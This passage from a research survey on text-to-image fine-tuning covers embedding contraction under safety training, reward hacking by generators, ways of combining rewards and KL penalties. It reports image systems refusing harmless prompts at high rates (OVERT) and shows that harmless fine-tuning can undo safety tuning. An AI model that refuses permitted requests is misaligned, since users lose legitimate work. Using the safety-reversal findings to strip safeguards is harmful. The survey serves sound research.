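Here z_i is the embedding of prompt i, scaled to length 1, and z̄ is the average embedding. The spread ratio is S for the safety-tuned encoder divided by S for the original, so a value below 1 means the embeddings have contracted. Because every embedding has length 1, S equals one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of prompts, including each prompt paired with itself. A ratio of 0.80 therefore means the average cosine distance between prompts has fallen by 20%. In the retriever example, the ratio for the two prompts would be about 0.25.

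The other measure checks whether each prompt keeps the same nearest neighbours. If N_old is the set of the K prompts closest to prompt i under the original encoder and N_new is the set under the tuned one, their Jaccard overlap is

J_i = |N_old ∩ N_new| / |N_old ∪ N_new|

If K = 5 and the two sets share three neighbours, they contain seven different prompts in total, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. A low value means that the encoder now groups prompts differently. For example, "three golden retrievers" might have been closest to "three dogs" before training but have a prompt about a cat among its neighbours afterwards.

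DES has a spread ratio of 0.80 and a TIFA score of 71.6. Adv-Unlearn's embeddings contracted more, to a ratio of 0.72, and its TIFA score is lower, at 63.1. DES shows a similar pattern across eleven prompt categories. A category's drop in TIFA correlates with its spread ratio at −0.86 and with its Jaccard overlap at −0.90. Food has the lowest spread ratio, 0.68, and the largest drop.

### Whether contraction causes the loss

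The comparison between methods is weak evidence of causation. Only four of the eight methods change the text encoder, and so few points can easily line up by chance. More aggressive safety training might also both contract the embeddings and damage prompt alignment, without one causing the other. Neighbourhood distortion explains little of the difference between DES and Adv-Unlearn, whose Jaccard overlaps are almost equal (0.52 and 0.50) although their TIFA scores differ by 8.5 points.

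Contraction also cannot be the only cause of lost prompt alignment. MACE and STEREO alter the denoising network instead of the text encoder, yet TIFA scores fell by 18.0% with MACE and 8.4% with STEREO.

The correlations across categories are harder to attribute to chance. If the eleven categories were independent, a correlation of −0.86 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.96 to −0.54. They aren't fully independent, because one prompt can contribute questions to several categories. The safety training may also have pushed food prompts into regions of the embedding space that the denoising network handles badly, and this shift, rather than the contraction that accompanied it, could have caused the damage.

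SAGE provides better evidence because it changes the suspected cause. It keeps DES's training objective and adds two terms. The first, max(0, S_old − S_new), penalises contraction but allows the embeddings to spread out. The second trains the encoder to preserve the pattern of similarities between each prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours. Yousaf and colleagues compute these similarities after shifting the new embeddings in the direction of "nudity". Without the shift, restoring the old neighbourhoods also restored some unsafe associations, and attack success rose from 1.1% to 4.3% in a smaller test.

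With both terms, the spread ratio rose from 0.80 to 0.96 and the Jaccard overlap from 0.52 to 0.63. TIFA rose from 71.6 to 75.4, close to the original model's 76.3, while attack success was 1.2%, compared with 1.0% for DES. So most of the loss in prompt alignment was unnecessary for this level of safety. Similarly, a combined reward recovered part of the CLIPScore loss in Han and Li's experiments.

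The spread term alone brought TIFA to 74.5. The neighbourhood term alone brought it to 76.0, which is 0.6 points higher than both terms together, though with attack success at 1.7%. Each score comes from one image per prompt, so that difference could be noise. Still, preventing contraction evidently didn't need to be a separate goal. The neighbourhood term may also have restored the spread, but the published comparison doesn't show whether it did.

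Both terms also keep the new encoder closer to the original, and any tighter restriction might have helped. A useful control would be DES with a heavier penalty on individual prompts, tuned to the same attack success rate. If TIFA stayed near 71.6, the case for the geometric explanation would be much stronger.

SAGE was less effective on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where TIFA fell from 79.1 to 75.7. AlignGuard caused about the same loss but was considerably less safe, with an attack success rate of 36.5% against 12.2% for SAGE.

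The penalty's weakness may be the most useful part of this work for reward fine-tuning. Keeping every harmless prompt close to its original embedding didn't preserve the differences between prompts. A KL penalty restricts the distribution of images instead of the embeddings, but it also limits the total change without specifying which distinctions to preserve.

### Prompts that produce no image

FID and CLIPScore are computed from images, so they also miss the harmless prompts that a system refuses. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured refusals on 1,800 prompts that sound risky but are harmless, such as a request for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in Minecraft. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large refused 2.0% of them, and the web version of DALL-E 3 refused 51.7%. These rates don't apply to everyday prompts, because the researchers kept only prompts that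 another model often refused.

Systems that responded more safely to harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. But some systems did better than others on both measures. The DALL-E 3 API refused 18.5% of the harmless prompts and responded safely to 67.4% of the harmful ones, while Imagen 3 refused 29.1% and responded safely to 57.5%.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the refusals largely to filters on prompts and finished images, and they left safety fine-tuning out of their benchmark. Their results therefore don't show that training a generator for safety makes it refuse more. Refusals are still another loss that a benchmark can miss if it scores only the returned images.

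Rewriting the prompts reduced refusals but often changed the request. For harmless prompts that mention illegal activities, rewriting cut the refusal rate of DALL-E 3's web version from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

### Harmless training that weakens safety

Later training can damage safety itself. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion on harmless Pokémon pictures. When both the safety tuning and the later fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the share of unsafe images rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. When both stages changed all the weights, it rose from 9.2% to 13.6%. When only the later stage used LoRA, it stayed at about 9%.

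The unsafe images returned early, before the model had fully learned the Pokémon style. To find out why, the researchers subtracted the weights added by the Pokémon training from the original model. The resulting model drew less nudity, even when the prompt asked for it. They conclude that the weights added by the Pokémon training partly reverse the safety tuning. To prevent this, they remove the safety weights during later fine-tuning and add them back afterwards, so that the new training has no safety tuning to reverse.

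Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, built a benchmark around this problem. It gives a model four scores between 0 and 1:

- Safety is the share of images that automatic classifiers judge harmless in response to harmful prompts.
- Prompt adherence is CLIPScore divided by the CLIPScore of Stable Diffusion 3.
- Quality is FID, rescaled so that the best of the compared methods scores almost 1 and the worst almost 0.
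- Robustness is 1 / (1 + exp(Δh)), where Δh is the increase in harmful output after fine-tuning on harmless data.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of four scores, so a single low score pulls it down sharply. STEREO scored 0.992 for safety, 0.927 for prompt adherence, 0.902 for quality and 0.383 for robustness. Its harmonic mean is 0.69, compared with an ordinary average of 0.80.

For the main test, Alam and colleagues fine-tuned eleven safety-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about 5,000 ordinary captioned photographs. In all eleven, FID improved and CLIPScore held steady or rose. Adv-Unlearn improved on both measures but scored only 0.159 for robustness. A developer who checked only CLIPScore and FID would have seen an improved model and missed any loss of safety.

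The size of that loss is hard to judge from the robustness scores. Under the formula, a model whose harmfulness doesn't change scores 0.5, and one that becomes safer scores higher. Seven of the eleven methods scored above 0.5 in this test. The safety formula treats harmfulness as a percentage, so a robustness score of 0.159 corresponds to a rise of only about 1.7 percentage points. If the researchers used the formula as printed, the scores can rank the methods but don't support their claim of a general collapse in safety. The Pokémon experiment is easier to interpret because it reports the share of unsafe images directly.

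SPQR also has the problem that Yousaf and colleagues identified, since it measures prompt adherence with CLIPScore and quality with FID. Adv-Unlearn scores 0.953 for prompt adherence on SPQR, but on the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.4, it lowered TIFA by 17.3% and the counting score from 63.6 to 44.5.

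## Beauty against object detection on one model, separately and together

The experiments described so far used different generators, rewards and measurements, so it is hard to tell which losses come from which reward. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained one generator with several rewards and tracked the same eight scores each time. Rewarding either the beauty of the images or the accuracy of their objects made the other worse.

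### One generator and four training runs

The generator, Janus-Pro, builds an image from tokens rather than by diffusion. Each token stands for a small patch, and the model generates it based on the prompt and the earlier tokens. A decoder then turns the grid of tokens into pixels. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, so reinforcement learning can raise or lower these probabilities directly. Hong and colleagues mainly used the version with one billion parameters and repeated the experiments on one with seven billion.

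They trained it on four rewards:

- HPS, the preference reward that made FLUX.1-dev's images oversaturated under GRPO.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes an image and a list of object names and returns each object's location with a confidence score.
- ORM (outcome reward model), a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

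The training prompts came from Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, who had trained Janus-Pro with GRPO. Their detector reward depends on the prompt:

- If the prompt gives numbers, the reward is the share of objects whose detected count is exactly right.
- If it gives a position, the reward is 0.6 · (position score) + 0.4 · (share of objects detected).
- Otherwise, it is the share of objects detected.

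The position score is 1 if the objects are far enough apart in the right direction and 0 if the direction is wrong. If the objects are too close together, the score is the overlap between their bounding boxes.

This reward is strict about counts. If the prompt asks for three dogs, an image with two scores no better than an image with none. But the reward doesn't measure how well the model draws each dog, so a dog with five legs gets full marks if the detector recognises it as a dog.

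Each run lasted about 3,000 steps. Of the eight tracked scores, HPS, the LAION aesthetic score, PickScore and DeQA (an image-quality rater) mainly reflect beauty or image quality. Grounding DINO, ORM and VQAScore (which uses a vision-language model's answers) reflect prompt alignment. UnifiedReward covers both.

### Each reward raises its own kind of score

Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the detector and ORM scores. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the score used for training but lowered the HPS, aesthetic and DeQA scores. The HPS model produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, while the detector and ORM models produced simpler scenes with the objects in the centre.

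PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, which none of the runs used as a reward, did not consistently rise. This suggests that the gains were narrow, though PickScore also did not reflect most of the damage in the FLUX.1-dev experiments.

Hong and colleagues plot the HPS run only up to step 1,200 because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards. Their plots of the other runs show no such collapse.

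Training on HPS and the detector together produced steadier, more moderate gains, but the images still looked saturated. In the larger model, training on the detector alone also raised the ORM score, so the gain in detection score is probably not just a quirk of the detector, although both scores could be higher for simple, centred objects.

### Malformed objects under every reward

All four runs produced malformed objects, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues suspected that the rewards could not detect these faults. To check, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with a well-formed image and a malformed one for the same prompt, and counted how often a reward model scored the well-formed image higher, with ties counting as half.

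| Reward model | Accuracy | Sound image higher | Malformed image higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |

HPS performed at about chance level. The aesthetic score was higher for the malformed image more often than chance would easily explain, so training on it could make malformed objects more common. The detector and ORM usually gave both images the same score. When the scores differed, the sound image scored higher about three times as often as the malformed one.

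These results explain why the rewards didn't remove malformed objects, but not why training would add them. If the pairs are representative of the images drawn in training, the covariance identity predicts little change under HPS and a slight improvement under the detector.

Hong and colleagues' other results suggest that most of the problem with malformed objects may have existed before training, although they describe it as a universal form of reward hacking. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports faithfulness scores on EvalAlign, a benchmark in which a vision-language model judges whether the content looks correct. The original one-billion-parameter model scored 0.764, and the four fine-tuned models scored between 0.756 and 0.784. If training had made many more objects malformed, the scores should have dropped further. The rewards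 seem to have failed to fix an existing fault rather than caused collateral degradation.

### Earlier evidence that reward models misjudge images

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, had already found that reward models often misjudge prompt alignment, which many of them are supposed to reward. Their benchmark, TIA2, has 550 prompts, each with 50 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Three people judged whether each of the 27,500 images matched its prompt.

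The metric for each prompt is the probability that a matching image scores higher than one that doesn't match. It has the same scale as accuracy in the malformed-object test, so 0.5 is chance.

| Reward model | Varied prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |

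All four models did worst on counting. Such errors can cause damage even without training. When Kim and colleagues used BLIP-2 to pick the best image from a set, its choices got worse as the set grew from 16 to 256 images. A larger set is more likely to contain an image that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

Their remedy, TextNorm, compares the image's score for the real prompt with its scores for similar but incorrect prompts:

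adjusted score = exp(r₀/τ) / [exp(r₀/τ) + Σ_j exp(r_j/τ)]

Here r₀ is the score for the real prompt, r_j is the score for incorrect prompt j, and τ sets how sharply the formula separates them. The formula turns a small difference in raw score between two counts into a large difference in the adjusted score. For example, if an image scores 0.22 for the real prompt, "two dogs", and 0.21 for "three dogs", the adjusted score with τ = 0.01 is 0.73. If the raw scores were swapped, it would be 0.27.

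Using TextNorm with ImageReward and PickScore raised accuracy on counting to 0.807, though Kim and colleagues lightly tuned TextNorm's settings on the same benchmark. They then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the new reward with DDPO. Human raters found that prompt alignment improved greatly but image quality got worse, so the more accurate alignment reward didn't prevent collateral degradation. Kim and colleagues suspect quality fell because the people who labelled TIA2 had focused on alignment, which made the reward favour alignment too.

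### When every trained model beats the original

The models' scores on WISE make it less clear that the crossed result on Janus-Pro is a case of degradation. WISE is a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge. For example, the image for "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should show mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

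| Reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

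Every fine-tuned version of the smaller model beat the original on all three measures. Even training with the detector, which lowered the aesthetic predictor's score, raised GPT-4o's aesthetic rating. The two measures may reflect different ideas of beauty, or GPT-4o may rate a picture more highly when its objects are correct. The effects may also differ between WISE prompts and the prompts used to track training.

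The evidence for a trade-off is stronger in the larger model. HPS training raised its aesthetic rating but lowered its consistency and realism, and detector training slightly lowered its realism and aesthetics. The HPS results were similar on a second benchmark, which uses two other fine-tuned models as judges. HPS training left the smaller model's prompt alignment almost unchanged (0.506 before and 0.507 after) but lowered the larger model's from 0.542 to 0.521.

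Whether training appears to improve or worsen a model can depend on how the benchmark combines its ratings, even for the same images. WISE gives consistency a weight of 0.7, realism 0.2 and aesthetics 0.1. With these weights, HPS training lowered the larger model's overall score from 0.469 to 0.451, and detector training left it at 0.469. With equal weights, HPS training would have raised the score from 0.511 to 0.514, and detector training would have lowered it from 0.511 to 0.502.

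The results also depend on when training stops. At a suitable step, the smaller HPS model produces more attractive images than the original and follows WISE prompts better. If training continues beyond about step 1,200, its scores collapse. Hong and colleagues don't state which checkpoint they tested on WISE, but its high aesthetic rating suggests it came from before the collapse.

A claim of degradation should therefore specify the property, how it was measured and what the model is compared with. Compared with the original, the smaller HPS model did not degrade on WISE. Its consistency rose to 0.296, though the ORM model's rose further, to 0.321. However, the HPS model's detector score fell during training. The detector score matters more to a developer whose users mostly ask for particular objects in particular places, while WISE matters more if their prompts resemble the benchmark's.

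### Adding a reward for well-formed objects

To reduce malformed objects, Hong and colleagues built another reward, ArtifactReward. It asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is

p(no) / [p(no) + p(yes)]

where the two terms are the probabilities the model gives to each answer.

A program improved the question without changing the model's weights. It collected examples the model had misjudged, had a language model reflect on the errors and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that worked best. The final question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic effects.

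ArtifactReward's accuracy on the 202 pairs was 0.80. Its accuracy on new images could be lower, because Hong and colleagues tuned the question on about 200 samples and don't say whether they kept the test pairs separate.

For the smaller model, adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised WISE realism from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered aesthetics from 0.61 to 0.55. Hong and colleagues attribute the aesthetic loss to less exaggerated colours, which some people would consider an improvement. The aesthetics score is still well above the original model's 0.38. The EvalAlign faithfulness score also rose, from 0.757 to 0.930, so that benchmark responds to the kind of fault ArtifactReward penalises.

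For the larger model, realism rose from 0.47 to 0.66, but consistency with the prompt rose only from 0.416 to 0.426, still below the original 0.434. Vision-language models supplied both the new reward and the ratings on all these benchmarks, so some of the gains may reflect shared preferences. Human ratings would help settle this.

Jiang and colleagues had already averaged the scores from four kinds of reward (a preference model, an object detector, a question-answering model and ORM), partly to stop the generator from exploiting any one of them. When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to this mixture, the smaller model's realism still rose from 0.49 to 0.56. The original four rewards had left considerable room to improve realism, which none of them measured well.

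### How one reward takes over a sum

*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) had already combined ImageReward for human preference, an object detector for composition, and a third reward for diversity and fairness. Its algorithm gave each reward its own prompts and trained on them in turn, so it didn't need to add the scores. But every update changed the same weights, so training for one reward could still undo progress on another.

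Later methods usually score every image with all the rewards and add the results:

R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + w_K·r_K

In GRPO, equal weights do not necessarily give rewards equal influence, because a reward's influence also depends on how much its scores vary within the group. The following invented group has five images and equal weights. The last column marks the images that a Pareto method, explained below, would make more likely ("up") or less likely ("down").

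| Image | Detector | HPS | Sum | GRPO advantage | Pareto method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.270 | 1.270 | 1.17 | up |
| B | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.800 | −1.02 | up |
| C | 0.50 | 0.260 | 0.760 | −1.20 | down |
| D | 1.00 | 0.250 | 1.250 | 1.07 | down |
| E | 0.75 | 0.265 | 1.015 | −0.02 | no change |

The detector almost entirely determines which images become more likely with training. Training makes image B much less likely even though it has the highest HPS score, and makes image D more likely even though it has the lowest.

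HPS outweighs the detector when the detector gives every image in a group the same score. Only the HPS differences then remain, and GRPO amplifies them however small they are. This may explain why the images in the joint run stayed saturated, even though HPS scores usually vary much less than detector scores. Hong and colleagues observed that the joint run remained biased towards gains in HPS, but didn't test this explanation.

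No fixed weight can correct both groups, because the detector has too much influence in one and none in the other. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) normalises each reward separately within the group and then combines the results. In a test with rewards for legible text, colour and PickScore, this produced the best text and colour scores of all the variants. It also produced a higher PickScore than an ordinary sum with four times the usual weight on PickScore. However, separate normalisation doesn't stop GRPO from amplifying meaningless differences within a single reward.

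### Rewarding only images that are good trade-offs

Pareto methods avoid adding the scores. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of images that no other image dominates.

In the invented group, A and B form the front. A scores better on the detector and B scores better on HPS, so neither dominates the other. A dominates C, D and E. *POCA* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the images on the front as positive examples for GRPO and the images that dominate no others, here C and D, as negative examples. E belongs to neither set, so it gets an advantage of zero. A large spread in detector scores can no longer make D a positive example.

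Fan and colleagues developed this method for images containing text. They found conflicting reward signals in 50 of 100 training samples. They report that their full method improved text accuracy, CLIP and HPS together, though it also ordered the prompts from easy to hard.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues applied a different Pareto method to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026). They used CLIP, HPS and two reward models, ICT and HP, from *Enhancing Reward Models for High quality Image Generation* (2025). ICT measures how well an image represents its prompt, and HP predicts human preference.

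Training on CLIP alone reproduced the trade-off seen in Janus-Pro. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen 7.3% and ICT 6.2%, while HPS had fallen 2.8% and HP 4.4%. Ba and colleagues note that several rewards can improve together while a model is far from the Pareto front, but that conflicts become unavoidable near it. This could explain why HPS training improved every WISE rating for the smaller Janus-Pro but not for the larger one, which started from a much higher level.

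Before training, their method draws 50 images for each prompt and records the scores on the Pareto front. During training, it pairs new images with points on the front to keep the total squared distance between their scores small. It then uses reward gradients to move the images towards those points.

Ba and colleagues argue that ordinary training causes reward hacking by setting one target for all prompts, although some prompts allow higher scores than others. The loss in ordinary training is a constant minus the weighted rewards, and the constant cannot cause the problem because it disappears from the gradient. The important difference is that this loss always favours a higher score, while the distance to the front shrinks to zero once an image reaches its target. The front therefore works like a separate stopping point for each prompt.

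The method also removes rewards. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o checks the images for signs of collapse. The method removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, each time returning to an earlier checkpoint. Training then continued with ICT and HP, eventually using fronts built from newly generated images.

The next table gives the percentage of images that scored higher than the original model's on each reward, and on all four at once.

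| Training | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 49.0 | 47.1 | 52.6 | 46.8 | 8.1 |
| HPS only | 50.1 | 41.7 | 37.1 | 88.3 | 8.0 |
| HP only | 52.5 | 90.3 | 44.3 | 57.3 | 13.7 |
| Sum with equal weights | 51.1 | 52.1 | 47.4 | 83.0 | 12.7 |
| Sum with HPS at one tenth of the weight | 52.0 | 57.2 | 44.1 | 79.9 | 12.4 |
| Pareto method | 56.4 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 61.7 | 17.1 |

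HPS dominated the sums even when it had only a tenth of the total weight. These runs used reward gradients, so a reward's influence depended on how steeply its score changed with the image. HPS may have been the easiest score to raise.

The Pareto method improved all four scores more often than any other method in the table, but only for 17.1% of images. More than half of its images did not improve on CLIP, yet the average CLIP score rose from 0.337 to 0.353. A few large gains could explain this, but the HPS-only model shows the same pattern with even fewer improved images, so the original model's average may be wrong.

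In a study with ten annotators and 300 prompts, people preferred the Pareto method's images to the original model's in 76% of comparisons, to those of a weighted sum in 80%, and to those from training on HP alone in only 61%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from HP, a reward that matches human preferences well, rather than from the Pareto method. Ba and colleagues measured HP's accuracy at 88%, compared with 73% for HPS, though one of the two test datasets came from the same paper as HP.

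### What no combination can protect

A weighted sum, separate normalisation and a Pareto front all use only the reward scores. If a well-formed image and a malformed one have identical scores, each method treats them the same. If the malformed image scores slightly higher on one reward and no lower on the rest, it dominates the well-formed one.

This occurs in all four example pairs that Hong and colleagues publish. In the table, the sound image's score comes first.

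| Prompt | HPS | Grounding DINO | ORM | ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair | 0.329 / 0.336 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.75 / 0.27 |
| A wooden table and a fabric hat | 0.288 / 0.289 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.91 / 0.35 |
| A bird above a scissors | 0.280 / 0.299 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.84 / 0.48 |
| A handbag left of a toaster | 0.227 / 0.290 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.60 / 1.0 | 0.79 / 0.44 |

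In each of these pairs, the malformed image dominates the sound one on HPS, the detector and ORM, so a Pareto method would favour it. Any set of positive weights would also favour it, so changing the weights cannot help. These pairs are chosen examples, and the sound image would win in many others.

The covariance identity extends this to whole distributions. For a property q and a fixed weighted sum of rewards,

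dE[q]/dλ = w₁·Cov(q, r₁) + w₂·Cov(q, r₂) + … + w_K·Cov(q, r_K)

A property that no reward measures can still improve if it tends to accompany high scores on some of the rewards. Combining HPS with the detector raised the smaller model's realism above what either achieved alone, although neither measures realism directly. This protection depends on the images the model currently generates and can disappear as training changes them.

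Adding ArtifactReward supplies the missing information, but the method of combining rewards still matters. A Pareto method would no longer rank the malformed handbag above the sound one, but it wouldn't penalise it either, since each image would score higher on at least one reward. An equally weighted sum of the four scores would still be higher for the malformed handbag, 2.63 to 2.52, because ORM's score gap in its favour is larger than ArtifactReward's gap against it. In the other three pairs, the sum would be higher for the sound image.

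ArtifactReward, HPS, the detector and ORM each score one image at a time, so no combination of the four can directly reward variety. The diversity and fairness reward in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* does so by scoring the distribution of images.

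## Training for legible text, and the penalty for leaving the original model

A text-recognition reward measures even less of an image than an object detector does. Liu and colleagues used one to test Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training the model with and without a KL penalty. Three later methods for limiting collateral degradation use Flow-GRPO as their baseline.

### What a text reader can score

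GPT-4o wrote 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, each asking for a sign with particular words on it. A text-recognition program reads the characters in each picture, and the reward falls from 1 towards 0 as more of them need correcting to match the requested words. This reward would penalise each wrong letter in the misspelt number words that LLaVA gave credit for in the turtle pictures.

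The reward uses only that string of characters from the picture. A sharp photograph of a shop front with the right name scores 1, and so does a noisy picture with the same letters in front of a smeared street. GRPO gives both the same advantage, so training does not favor the sharp one.

To save time, Liu and colleagues generated the training pictures in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which blurs fine detail and shifts the colours. The text reader could still score these rougher pictures, and training on them improved the lettering in the 40-step pictures that users would see.

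Training on a reward that doesn't measure sharpness doesn't automatically reduce sharpness. If blurred and sharp pictures were equally legible, the covariance between sharpness and reward would be zero, and the covariance identity would predict no change. When sharpness does fall, either plain, blurred backgrounds make letters easier to recognise, or the weights drift in directions that don't affect the reward, or both.

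### Better signs and better counting

Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92. In a separate run, Liu and colleagues used the GenEval benchmark's rules to reward composition, and the overall GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95. Scores rose from 0.50 to 0.95 for counting, from 0.24 to 0.99 for positioning objects, and from 0.52 to 0.86 for matching attributes to objects.

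The reward came from the same kind of detector that GenEval uses, so GenEval is not a held-out metric here. But other tests suggest that the model learned to compose pictures. After training with 60 kinds of object, it scored 0.90 on 20 kinds it had not trained on, up from 0.64. After training on prompts for two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, whose prompts differ considerably from GenEval's, the score for two-dimensional positioning rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while texture fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724.

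### The same training with and without the penalty

The next table gives each run's score on its own task, followed by five scores on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts that none of the runs used for training.

| Training | Task score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
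| Text, with penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore, with penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

Without the penalty, training for text or composition lowered all five scores. The composition run, which trained on GenEval, did more damage, halving the ImageReward score and cutting the DeQA quality rating by almost a third. With the penalty, the task scores were nearly the same as without it, most of the damage disappeared, and the three preference scores ended above the original model's. The aesthetic score still fell a little in both runs.

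The penalty slowed training, but it also reduced the damage at a given reward. Liu and colleagues' training curves show that the penalised runs took longer to reach the same high reward as the unpenalised runs, but had better image quality when they reached it. A developer therefore couldn't get the same result by stopping an unpenalised run early.

The penalty seems to have little effect on quality in the PickScore runs, where the damage was a loss of variety. Without the penalty, different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. Liu and colleagues show this repetition in sample images and report that the penalty prevented it. But in the DRIFT experiments, which used the same generator and reward, the penalty preserved only slightly more variety. The two groups may have used penalties of different strength, and sample images can look varied even after a large loss of variety.

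### What the penalty protects

At each denoising step, the trained model and the reference model draw from normal distributions with the same spread. The KL divergence between them then simplifies to

penalty at step t = C_t · ‖v_new − v_ref‖²

where v_new and v_ref are the velocities that the two models predict, and C_t depends only on the time step and the noise level. Nothing in this formula refers to what the picture shows. Correcting a letter and blurring a wall cost the same if they change the velocity by the same amount. The difference is that correcting the letter also raises the reward, so it can be worth its cost, while blurring the wall usually isn't.

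At the exact optimum of the penalised objective, two pictures with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the original model. Every picture with the right letters has a reward of 1, so for any positive penalty, the share of those pictures with blurred backgrounds stays at its original level. In practice, training doesn't reach the optimum exactly and a very weak penalty may do little, but the result helps explain why the penalty works so well for text. It also explains why the penalty works less well with a preference reward such as HPS. HPS gives glossy pictures slightly higher scores, and that gain can outweigh the penalty for making pictures glossier.

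A penalty strong enough to preserve the original model's strengths can also preserve its faults. Suppose a prompt asks for ten objects, and the original model draws ten in 1% of its pictures and nine in the rest. The counting reward is 1 for ten objects and 0.9 for nine. With a penalty strength of b = 0.05, the optimal fine-tuned model still draws ten objects in only about 7% of its pictures. With b = 0.01, it does so in over 99%.

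He and colleagues found this kind of trade-off when they trained the same generator to count between one and nine objects. All the fine-tuned models in this table were trained for 2,000 steps.

| Training | Accuracy, 1–9 objects | Accuracy, 10 objects | Accuracy, 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, penalty 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
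| GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Longer training might have narrowed these gaps, as it did in Liu and colleagues' GenEval runs, but a developer with a fixed budget gets a model that is worse at counting.

### Damage at different penalty strengths

The right penalty strength is hard to guess, and testing several takes a lot of compute. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) trained SDXL separately at many strengths, and each model took about 336 GPU-hours. It used direct preference optimisation on the Pick-a-Pic choices, with a strength parameter that controlled how far the model could move from the original. The strengths ranged from 250 to 10,000, on a different scale from Flow-GRPO's.

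They used the model with a penalty strength of 2,000 as the healthy reference and computed the FID between its images and those of three models with weaker penalties, using 1,000 prompts. They measured average preference scores and CLIP similarity on a separate set of 500 prompts.

| Penalty strength | FID from the 2,000 model | PickScore | HPS | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 72.98 | – | – | – |
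| 500 | 61.61 | 0.2273 | 0.2869 | 0.3628 |
| 750 | 50.04 | – | – | – |
| 1,000 | – | 0.2314 | 0.2919 | 0.3757 |
| 2,000 | – | 0.2313 | 0.2921 | 0.3752 |
| 5,000 | – | 0.2311 | 0.2916 | 0.3763 |
| 10,000 | – | 0.2308 | 0.2903 | 0.3752 |

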